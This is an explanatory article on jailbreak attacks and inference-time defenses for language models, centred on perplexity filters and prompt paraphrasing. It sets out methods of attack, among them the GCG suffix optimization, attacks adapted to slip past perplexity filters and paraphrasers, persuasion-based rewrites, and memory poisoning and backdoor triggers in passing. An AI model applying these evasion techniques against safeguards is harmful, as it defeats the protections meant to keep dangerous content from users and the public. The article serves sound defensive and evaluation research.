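# Adaptive Attacks on Inference-Time Jailbreak Defenses for Language Models

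## Jailbreaks, inference-time defenses and adaptive attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Large language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which include material that developers do not want a public chatbot to reproduce, such as help with weapons or fraud. Developers therefore give the model further training, usually called alignment or safety training, after which it declines plainly worded requests for such material.

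Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, describe a jailbreak as a transformation T applied to a harmful request P that the model refuses. The attacker sends the result, T(P), to the model, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the answer does what P asked for. The judge needs to see P because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found that most successful transformations fell into three groups. Some put the request in a form that safety training barely covered, such as a rare language or an encoding. Others work like social engineering, with invented personas and cover stories. Those in the third group are generated by an optimization algorithm and tend to look like gibberish.

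Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows that text against the user's wishes. For example, a hidden order in a message might make a mail assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to models taking in instructions and data through one channel. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the two attacks as separate stages of one intrusion. Injection brings the attacker's text into the model's context, and jailbreaking gets the model to drop its restrictions. One planted text can do both. NIST classes jailbreaks as part of "direct" prompt injection, while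 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use "prompt injection" only when a bad actor works against the user, which is the easier convention to follow.

### Why developers put defenses around a finished model

Developers can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks by training it further. Xu and colleagues count retraining among the most common defenses and call it durable, since the resistance is in the model's parameters and adds almost no overhead when the model is used. But developers must repeat the work for every model, and each round takes computing power, expertise and carefully chosen data. A company that rents a model through an interface usually cannot retrain it, but does control its input and output text.

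An inference-time defense protects a model during use without changing its parameters. Such defenses appeal to small organizations, but relying on them is risky. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested several lightweight filters of this kind on open models. The filters stopped straightforward attacks, but long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently got through.

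An inference-time defense can act at five points between prompt and answer. An **input filter** examines the prompt before the model sees it and can block it. The filter may be a trained classifier or a simple measurement such as perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as gibberish. **Input rewriting** alters the prompt before the model receives it. For instance, a second model may paraphrase the prompt, which is meant to preserve the meaning of an ordinary request but disrupt a finely tuned attack string. **Random perturbation** also relies on attack strings being fragile. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes characters in each, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. **Added instructions** surround the user's text with the developer's own, such as a reminder to refuse harmful requests. An **output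 check** uses a classifier or a language model to read the finished answer and withholds it if it looks harmful.

The categories of defense overlap. Xu and colleagues classify SmoothLLM, the best-known perturbation defense, as a filter that acts after the model has answered, presumably because it combines the model's answers. They also list a group of defenses that intervene while the model is generating its answer. All four of their examples need access to the model's internals, so people who can only use the model through an API can't apply them.

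Developers can stack these layers, which helps to the extent that the layers fail on different attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. NIST warns that a language model used to guard another can itself be attacked, and that its failures may coincide with those of the model it guards.

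### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report a single number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios that succeed according to a stated judge. If an attacker tries 200 requests and the judge counts 30 harmful answers, the ASR is 15%. Judges make mistakes, so the same answers can yield different rates depending on the judge.

The attack success rate (ASR) also leaves out how successes are spread across requests. Xu and colleagues propose also measuring this spread, by repeating an attack on each request and taking the standard deviation of the per-request success rates. Suppose two attacks both have an ASR of 50%, but one always works on half the requests and never on the rest, while the other works half the time on every request. An attacker who can try each request ten times gains nothing from repeating the first attack. With the second,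 if the tries are independent, he gets an answer to about 999 requests in 1,000. The second attack is therefore a much greater threat when attackers can keep retrying.

The survey scores a defense by dividing the reduction in ASR by the ASR without the defense. A defense that lowers ASR from 80% to 8% scores 0.9, as does one that lowers it from 10% to 1%, so the raw rates belong beside the ratio.

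### What the attacker knows

An ASR means little without a description of the attacker. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

- A **white-box** attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters.
- A **black-box** attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and can only send inputs and look at what comes back.
- A **gray-box** attacker knows part of it, for example the model's architecture without its parameters.

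Nasr and colleagues split the black-box level further, because some services return the probabilities for each word and others return only the text. An attacker can use the probabilities to judge whether an attack is getting closer to working.

Researchers disagree about what kind of attacker a defense should withstand. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, treated white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the practical goal. They reasoned that commercial developers keep their parameters secret and that anyone who holds a model's parameters can train the refusals away. They also proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget, since a defense that greatly increases the computation an attack needs has some value. Nasr and colleagues take the older view from computer security, which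 assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. They do not consider a defense secure in any deep sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

Both positions are reasonable, depending on the threat. A shop that wants to deter casual misuse of its customer-service bot can rely on a defense that only makes attacks more expensive, but a laboratory that fears a determined group seeking help with a weapon cannot, because such a group will pay for the day of computing needed to break it.

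### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that many defense builders have used in their tests. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix of 20 tokens chosen by an algorithm. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

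The algorithm needs a target. Zou and colleagues could have asked for one particular harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many requests. They asked only that the model begin by agreeing to the request and restating it. A model that has begun that way will probably carry on. The quantity to minimize is therefore

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix),

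which falls as the opening becomes more likely.

An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly in whatever direction helps, but tokens are discrete, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. At each step it keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible single-token changes. It draws 512 candidates from this pool at random, runs the model on each, and continues from the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps it has tested 256,000 candidates. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for an attack on two models at once, and estimate that this takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

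In the original experiments, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to give a harmful answer to 99 of 100 requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat to 56. Zou and colleagues also optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, where it worked for 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama. Suffixes optimized on open models also carried over to commercial models, to which the attackers had only black-box access. The best suffix optimized on a mix of open models had an ASR of 47.4% on GPT-3.5. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked, the ASR rose to 86.6% on GPT-3.5 but reached only 2.1% on Claude 2.

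These models date from 2023, so the rates should not be taken to describe current systems. GCG remained in use as a benchmark, but its suffixes look like gibberish, so a defense can beat it just by detecting gibberish.

### Static and adaptive tests

Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks all 100 jailbreak prompts in a published collection, for a measured ASR of 0%. An attacker then studies the filter, notices that it reacts to gibberish and a few stock phrases, and writes 100 new prompts in ordinary prose that avoid both. The filter blocks 12 of them, so the ASR is 88%. These figures are invented, but the situation is common. Only the second test shows how the filter performs once attackers know about it.

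A static test uses attack texts written before the defense existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or optimizes the attack with this particular defense in mind. Using an optimizer does not by itself make a test adaptive. When GCG is run in its published form against a filtered model, it searches for a suffix that defeats the model and does not take the filter into account. To adapt GCG, the attacker has to change what it minimizes, for instance by adding a penalty for whatever the filter looks for. Nasr and colleagues identify the unadapted use of GCG and the reuse of fixed prompt collections as common faults in papers on language-model defenses.

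Researchers studying image classifiers had already encountered a subtler version of the problem, in which a defense hinders the attacker's optimizer but successful attacks still exist. The term for this, obfuscated gradients, dates from 2018.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, tuning their methods to each one. Most of the defenses had a reported attack success rate (ASR) near zero, but under the tuned attacks the ASR rose above 90% for most of the 12.

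### What a failed attack proves

A defense's robustness is the share of harmful requests on which it holds against the strongest attack that the stated limits allow. Researchers can't try every attack, so they measure the share on which it holds against the attacks they did try. This measured share is always equal to or higher than the true robustness, because an untried attack may be stronger. Adaptive attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, as in the checklist of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which also requires that attackers have access to the whole defense from end to end. An attack that fails on every request gives an upper bound of 100%, which doesn't rule out any level of robustness.

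The bound is useful only if the attack was good, and weak attacks are hard to recognize. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), a study of image classifiers, notes that even with adaptive attacks it is "non-trivial to detect suboptimal attacks in the first place". A low ASR could mean that the defense is strong or that the attacker made a programming error.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on more than a certain share of inputs, so it gives a lower bound on a defense's true robustness. For example, if a certificate guarantees that a defense holds on 40% of requests, and the best attack so far succeeds on 3%, true robustness is between 40% and 97%. If a later attack succeeds on 55%, the range narrows to between 40% and 45%. No future attack can reduce the lower bound as long as the proof is correct and the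 attacker stays within the limits.

Those conditions are hard to meet. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a 2020 survey, adds that such a proof covers the inputs examined and does not automatically extend to others. Certificates also tend to guarantee only modest robustness. In 2022, certified image classifiers still had lower robustness than researchers measured by attacking classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

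Breaking a defense does not prove that its underlying idea is worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen image-classifier defenses but leaves open that some versions of the techniques may help. Anyone who claims that a version does help needs to show it with a strong adaptive evaluation.

### The cost to harmless users

A defense can bring the ASR to zero by refusing every request. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a defense that always returns safe-looking, uninformative text can look robust on the usual metrics. Every ASR therefore needs to be paired with a measurement of utility, meaning how well the defended system still does ordinary work. They calculate the change in utility as the score on harmless tasks with the defense minus the score without it, so a negative result means the defense reduced utility.

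Filters do harm by refusing harmless requests. Jain and colleagues ran a perplexity filter over ordinary instructions and found that it flagged about one in ten. On a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day, it would wrongly flag about 10,000. If 100 real attacks arrived the same day and the filter caught them all, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Defenses that rewrite or perturb prompts refuse fewer harmless requests but degrade the model's answers more. NIST notes that paraphrasing can be expensive or worsen the model's performance, and that combining answers from many perturbed prompts takes several model calls per prompt and may lower quality.

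Jain and colleagues considered it untenable for a filter to wrongly discard one in ten prompts. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense, such as paraphrasing, so that a false alarm would lead to a slightly worse answer rather than a refusal.

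## Perplexity filters

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and these probabilities are tiny for most of GCG's gibberish suffixes. A perplexity filter calculates these probabilities for an incoming prompt and refuses the prompt if the text is too improbable. The filter needs no examples of attacks. It also doesn't check what the prompt asks for, so a harmful request in plain English passes as easily as a harmless one.

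### Averages and windows

For a prompt of n tokens, the filter calculates the average negative log-probability per token:

A = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and the prompt passes if A is below a threshold T. Perplexity is e to the power of A, so a threshold on perplexity is equivalent to a threshold on A. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to an A of about 6.9. If A is 3, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 20, and if A is 9, about 1 in 8,100.

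Suppose an attacker appends a 20-token suffix with an average negative log-likelihood of 9 to a request of 20 ordinary tokens averaging 3. The whole prompt averages 6, so a filter with a threshold of 5 blocks it. If the attacker puts the same suffix after 180 ordinary tokens, the average drops to 3.6 and the prompt passes. *AmpleGCG* (2024) trained a model to generate GCG-like suffixes and got a high attack success rate against a perplexity detector by repeating the request in the prompt.

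A windowed filter averages over short stretches of the prompt and flags the prompt if any stretch's average exceeds the threshold. With ten-token windows, the suffix in the example scores 9 whether 20 or 180 ordinary tokens come before it.

Jain et al. (2023) tested both versions and used consecutive chunks of the prompt as windows. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras, et al., 2025) instead slides the window one token at a time. The difference matters for short suffixes. If a ten-token suffix is split evenly between two chunks, each chunk averages only 6, but a sliding window at some point covers exactly the suffix and averages 9.

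Measuring perplexity over windows makes false alarms more likely. An average over ten tokens fluctuates more than an average over a hundred, so one odd name or a snippet of code can push a harmless window over the limit. The filter also uses the highest window perplexity in the prompt, so long prompts have more chances to exceed the limit.

The defender can take the probabilities from the protected model or from a separate one. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that a well-implemented filter may add no computation, because the protected model produces these probabilities anyway. People who build on a commercial model often cannot see its token probabilities, so they use a small open model such as GPT-2.

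### The first measurements

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG's published code on 67 harmful requests and generated 1,407 attack prompts in 50 hours on one GPU. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 when measured with GPT-2.

The lowest scores, all below 18, belonged to prompts that still carried GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because the starting suffix does not jailbreak anything, and every remaining prompt scored above 200. Repetition is easy for a model to predict, so a string that nobody would write in earnest can have a very low perplexity.

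Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. With this threshold, none of those requests triggers the filter by itself, so if the filter flags an attacked request, the suffix must be the cause. For the windowed version, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token chunk in the same collection.

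They then tested 20-token GCG suffixes on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. Without a filter, the ASR was 96% on Guanaco, 79% on Vicuna, 70% on Falcon, 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM. The plain filter let through 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter let through none. Like Alon and Kamfonas's test, this one was static.

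### Harmless prompts that look improbable

AdvBench requests are short, plain English sentences, but people send chatbots many other kinds of text. Jain and colleagues tested their filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary tasks. Averaged across models, 93.71% passed the plain filter and 91.13% passed the windowed one. The windowed filter passed 97.52% of the instructions on ChatGLM but only 83.85% on Guanaco.

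Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Some had ten times the perplexity of the GCG prompts. The high scores came mostly from single words and short phrases, especially ones with non-English text, mathematics, code or misspellings.

GCG prompts, by contrast, are fairly long, because the attack appends a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. On prompts held back from training, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. Its F2 score was 94.2%, against 87.2% for a filter that flagged any prompt with perplexity above 1,000. F2 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. They did not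 test the classifier against an attack designed to evade it.

Shi and colleagues doubt that one threshold can suit every subject, since code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. They tested the filter against prompt injection, scoring only the retrieved email, which the attacker controls. It detected 75% of gibberish injections optimized on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it detected 68% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A window of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off, whereas Jain and colleagues got their best results with ten.

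### Attackers who also minimize perplexity

Jain and colleagues adapted GCG to the filter by adding a second term, for perplexity, to its loss:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss for the agreeing opening) + α × (loss for perplexity)

The weight α sets how strongly the attack optimizes for passing the filter. At 0 the attack is ordinary GCG, and at 1 it optimizes only for probable text and ignores the harmful request. The attack success rate was measured on 100 AdvBench requests at weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

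As the weight grew, the ASR quickly fell below the rate at which the models answered the same requests with no suffix. At 0.1, the largest weight at which the attack still worked, the attack prompts almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Jain and colleagues also tried shorter suffixes, which contain fewer improbable tokens. They kept the weight at 0.1 and the window at ten tokens:

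| Suffix length | ASR without the filter | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token suffix did best at both passing the filter and jailbreaking the model. Shorter suffixes can attack better because GCG tests a limited number of candidates, and every extra token enlarges the space it has to search. Jain and colleagues reported the two rates separately. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would achieve both. The share would be lower if the suffixes that pass the filter tend to be weaker attacks.

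Jain and colleagues concluded that text differs from images, where detectors of adversarial inputs had failed even when attackers did not know the detector's parameters. They would have expected an image optimizer to easily satisfy a loss that combines attack success with evading the detector, but the text optimizer could not find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. They called the success of filtering surprising and worth remembering. They also warned that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future", and that better optimizers would make language-model security look more like computer vision again.

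Jain and colleagues tested only one optimizer, with the computing budget of the original GCG work, and added a hand-designed term for each component of the defended system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later white-box attack that instead optimizes through the whole system at once.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a simplified test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". On three models, a perplexity threshold perfectly separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts. When the researchers adapted the suffixes to the filter, the suffixes' perplexity fell well below that of natural prompts, so any threshold that caught them would have blocked the natural prompts too. The test shows that optimized suffixes need not look improbable, but it does not predict jailbreak rates,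 because getting a model to print one harmless word may well be easier than getting instructions for a crime.

The attacker can also do without the weight α. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) adapts GCG to a filter that estimates probabilities from counts of short word sequences. It applies the filter when GCG shortlists replacement tokens, the only step at which tokens that fail the filter can enter the suffix. The attacker therefore does not need to balance two losses or spend computation on candidates that the filter would block.

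### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary text

GCG starts with gibberish, and the adapted versions try to make it look more natural. Jailbreaks written by people are already fluent. A cover story in ordinary prose is about as predictable as other ordinary prose, so its perplexity is almost no help in detecting the attack.

Alon and Kamfonas included 79 human-written GPT-4 jailbreaks in their dataset. The perplexity of these prompts resembled that of regular text, and the classifier, which used perplexity and token length, missed all 23 in its test set.

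Some automated attacks also pass the filter without adaptation. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested ArtPrompt, an attack that replaces the sensitive words in a request with pictures of the letters drawn in keyboard characters. Its average ASR on five models was 52% without a perplexity filter and 50% with one. These pictures are mostly repeated symbols and spaces, so they may have low perplexity for the same reason as the row of exclamation marks.

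*Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes an attack that puts demonstrations of the desired behavior into the prompt before the harmful request. Perplexity filters did not affect the attack's success rate on Llama-2. The added text lowered the perplexity of the whole prompt and raised its windowed perplexity only slightly.

Mura and colleagues ran a more demanding test of the filter itself. They used a sliding ten-token window, scored prompts with a version of Llama-3-8B, and set the threshold so that only 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts would exceed it. The attacks covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the ASR before and after filtering on two of the models:

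| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Vicuna-13B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimizes a gibberish suffix | 89.9% → 0% | 79.3% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves long templates first written by people | 89.3% → 0% | 61.6% → 0% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request repeatedly | 66.0% → 18.9% | 56.6% → 18.9% |
| TAP | Extends PAIR with a branching search | 70.0% → 14.5% | 69.8% → 20.1% |
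| LatentBreak | Replaces single words with synonyms | 74.8% → 66.7% | 87.4% → 83.7% |

Mura and colleagues found that the sliding window caught short improbable stretches in AutoDAN's long templates, which are fluent on average and which AutoDAN's developers had presented as a way around perplexity filters. They argue that earlier evaluations underrated these filters by averaging over whole prompts. PAIR and TAP also lost most of their successes. Their prompts were more than five times as long as the original requests, and Mura and colleagues attribute the losses to local perplexity spikes in the extra text. None of these attackers had adapted to a sliding window, so the results show only how well the filter works against existing attacks.

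LatentBreak, Mura and colleagues' own attack, lengthened the requests by only about 6% on these two models. It replaces words with synonyms that move the target model's internal representation of the prompt closer to the average for harmless prompts, while a second model checks that the meaning stays the same. The attack needs access to the target model's internals. It does not minimize perplexity, and Mura and colleagues expect that adding a perplexity penalty could make it pass the filters more often.

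In the same experiments, Vicuna answered 34% of the harmful requests without any attack, and the filter stopped none of those answers. Shi and colleagues saw a similar limit with prompt injection, where perplexity filtering worked well on gibberish injections but poorly on readable ones.

Checking the model's answer avoids the weakness that perplexity filters have against natural-sounding attacks. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compares GCG suffixes with suffixes made of more natural text, which had an advantage against a perplexity filter. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier applied to the model's answers, blocked between 52% and 56% of them for both kinds of suffix.

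### Perplexity filters as a standard comparison

Researchers still test new attacks against perplexity filters, partly because the filters are easy to build. *SlotGCG* (2026), which improves GCG by changing where the optimized tokens go, lists the perplexity filter among its representative defenses and describes the filter's effect on GCG-type attacks as moderate. This effect is far weaker than the near-total detection of 2023, so a result against a perplexity filter means little unless the filter's settings are reported.

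The most common rule, from Jain and colleagues, sets the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of unmodified harmful requests. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) uses this rule with GPT-2 as the scoring model, aiming for no false alarms on natural requests. The rule guarantees this only for the requests used to set the threshold. When Jain and colleagues applied it with other scoring models, the plain filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions.

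The filter in that evaluation averages perplexity over the whole prompt, so an attacker can lower the average by adding ordinary text. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses a sliding window for this reason.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter at several thresholds. Their attack plants false information in an AI agent's long-term memory, rather than jailbreaking the model, and a trigger phrase can later retrieve that information and change the agent's answers. The filter discards any new memory entry whose GPT-2 perplexity exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 200, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, and the agent's accuracy on harmless queries was 86%. Lowering the threshold to 75 cut the attack's success rate to 40%, but accuracy fell to 71% because the filter also discarded useful memories. The same change cut the success rate of AgentPoison,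 an earlier attack with less natural triggers, from 39% to zero.

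## Paraphrasing and retokenizing the prompt

A perplexity filter either passes the prompt unchanged or blocks it. Paraphrasing and retokenization instead change the prompt before the model reads it, so they do not have to detect an attack. Both assume that an optimized suffix works only if the model receives the exact tokens the optimizer chose, while an ordinary request still makes sense after these changes.

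### Rewriting the prompt with a second model

Paraphrasing uses a second language model, the paraphraser, to reword prompts before the protected model receives them. If a user asks how to break into a network and appends 20 tokens of gibberish, the paraphraser should reword the question and leave out the gibberish. The protected model then receives a plain harmful request, the kind its safety training prepared it to refuse.

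Jain and colleagues borrowed the idea from image classification, where some defenses use a generative model to encode and decode each image, aiming to preserve the object while removing the attacker's small pixel changes. These defenses often produced obfuscated gradients, and attackers who knew about them got past them by modifying the optimization. Jain and colleagues named one such defense from 2022 that nobody had yet broken, but later analyses suggested that it might just take a lot of computation to attack. A paraphraser has more freedom than an image decoder because it can drop an entire suffix, while the decoder has to reproduce the whole picture.

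The paraphraser was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), limited to 100 tokens per paraphrase. The attacks were GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco and also tested on Alpaca. The last column shows how often each model answered the same harmful requests with no suffix and no defense.

| Model | ASR with suffix | ASR with suffix, after paraphrasing | ASR with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
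| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, and on Vicuna it never turned a failed attack into a successful one. But it could not make a model refuse more often than it did without an attack. Alpaca already answered 95% of the harmful requests in that case, so even a perfect paraphraser would have left it answering nearly all of them.

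Alpaca's rate nevertheless fell slightly below the no-attack rate, because ChatGPT sometimes recognized a harmful request and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of two models. Shi and colleagues describe the same effect as an extra layer of filtering, because the protected model never sees the original text.

### What rewording does to ordinary prompts

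Jain and colleagues also paraphrased harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts that contain worked examples for the model to imitate.

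Later measurements differ on how much paraphrasing lowers answer quality. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Paraphrasing lowered the average grade from 8.71 to 8.43 on GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.69 on Vicuna-13B. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score much more, from 8.97 to 7.99. Shi and colleagues expected paraphrasing to do the most harm on long, detailed prompts, though the average text-quality score in their own test hardly changed (0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it).

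### Getting an attack through the paraphraser

Jain and colleagues outlined a two-stage adaptive attack. The attacker first optimizes a suffix that jailbreaks the target model, then optimizes another prompt that makes the paraphraser pass this suffix to the target model unchanged. The researchers tried the second stage with GCG, and the paraphraser reproduced all ten tokens of the attack string.

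The test was a single demonstration, and it used a different paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the optimizer needs the paraphraser's parameters and ChatGPT's are secret. Jain and colleagues concluded that in the white-box setting existing optimizers could defeat paraphrasing, but not perplexity filtering. The attack on paraphrasing looked more difficult to them when the attacker did not know the paraphraser or its instructions. They left open whether an attack optimized on one paraphraser would work against another.

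An attacker may not need to optimize anything against the paraphraser. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple", evaluates a defense that uses ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts. The defense stopped nearly 100% of ordinary GCG suffixes on three models fine-tuned to avoid the word. When the researchers asked the paraphraser in plain English to copy the suffix unchanged, the three models printed the word in about 90%, 63% and 82% of tests.

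The attacker needs the target model's parameters to find the suffix, but only needs to know about the defense that a paraphraser is in use. The attack has an advantage over a real jailbreak, because ChatGPT is unlikely to refuse to paraphrase a question about a color but might refuse to paraphrase a request for a weapon.

Wang and colleagues ran a black-box test with real harmful requests, using PAIR, the attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. They ran it once against the undefended model, adding paraphrasing only afterwards, and once against the whole system, so that PAIR got feedback on prompts that had already gone through the paraphraser:

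| Target model | No defense | Paraphrasing added after the attack | PAIR run through the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 36% |

Paraphrasing clearly did not protect Vicuna or Llama-2 from an attacker who could query the defended system (last column), though it looks like a good defense in the middle column. On GPT-3.5 it still cut the ASR by almost half against that attacker. The test used 50 requests, so the rise from 92% to 96% on Vicuna is a difference of two requests and means little.

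Simpler forms of rewriting have mostly been tested only against attacks that were not designed to beat them. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defenses, replacing words with synonyms was surprisingly effective, but deleting words not found in a dictionary left one attack with a 91% success rate on Vicuna. The attacks were developed against undefended models, so these results do not show how well synonym replacement would work against an attacker who expected it.

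### Attacks that work through meaning

PAIR can adapt to paraphrasing easily because it writes its attacks in ordinary language. A good paraphrase drops GCG's suffix because the suffix has no meaning to preserve. But if a user asks for instructions for a crime as part of a scene in a novel, and the model answers because of the fictional frame, a good paraphrase still mentions the novel, the scene and the instructions. A paraphraser that dropped the frame would also spoil the prompts of people who really are writing novels.

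In an example from Wang and colleagues, a PAIR prompt cast GPT-3.5 as a master criminal planning a heist, and the model complied. The paraphraser reworded the prompt but kept the role, the target and the deadline, and the model still produced a plan.

*AutoDAN* (2023) tested paraphrasing as a defense for Vicuna-7B on 100 AdvBench requests, using GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. GCG's ASR fell from 97% to 6%, but the ASR of AutoDAN's readable prompts fell only from 97% to 68%. To explain the gap, the paper reports that the paraphraser usually discarded GCG's garbled characters, while the AutoDAN prompts kept their meaning.

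Persuasion gives a similar result. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* describes a model trained to rewrite harmful requests with 40 techniques of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority or emotion. The attack went through the techniques up to ten times for each of 50 requests, and counted a success only when a GPT-4 judge gave an answer the highest harmfulness score:

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
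|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% |

The attack was not adapted to either defense. Both defenses were least effective on GPT-4, perhaps because a more capable model better understands an altered prompt, including the persuasive part.

Paraphrasing weakens attacks that have a clear meaning but depend on their wording. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) describes an attack in which GPT-4 rewrites a jailbreak prompt in obscure language, on the theory that safety training covers such language poorly. Paraphrasing with ChatGPT cut the attack success rate from 75% to 24% on Llama-2-70B, mostly because the paraphrase was easier to understand, and from 100% to 69% on Vicuna-7B. The rate rose from 29% to 30% on GPT-4 and from 22% to 27% on Llama-3-70B,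 but paraphrasing with GPT-4 instead lowered it on these two models.

Jiang and colleagues found the same unevenness with ArtPrompt, an attack that draws sensitive words with keyboard characters. Paraphrasing cut its average ASR from 52% to 39%, which they attribute to the paraphraser disrupting the drawings. Most of the drop came from Claude, where ASR fell from 52% to 8%, while on Llama-2 it rose from 20% to 30%.

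The defender can have the second model summarize the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. In the study of persuasive prompts, having GPT-4 reduce each prompt to its core question lowered the ASR to between 22% and 46%. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them lowered it to 2% on Llama-2 and GPT-4 and 4% on GPT-3.5. This tuned summarizer also kept the ASR of GCG and PAIR, which it had not seen in training, at or below 8%.

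Summarizing the prompt lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 8.97 to 6.65. Context that makes a harmful request persuasive is hard to distinguish from context that makes a harmless request worth answering, so a summarizer that removes one will tend to remove the other. The study did not optimize an attack against the summarizer, so the low attack success rates were measured only against static attacks.

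### Working back from the answer

Round-trip translation paraphrases a prompt by translating it into another language and then back again. *AdvBDGen* (2024) points out that this triples the number of queries and can lose the meaning of rare words. The paper's experiments concern backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Triggers made of ordinary phrases or based on meaning survived round trips through several languages.

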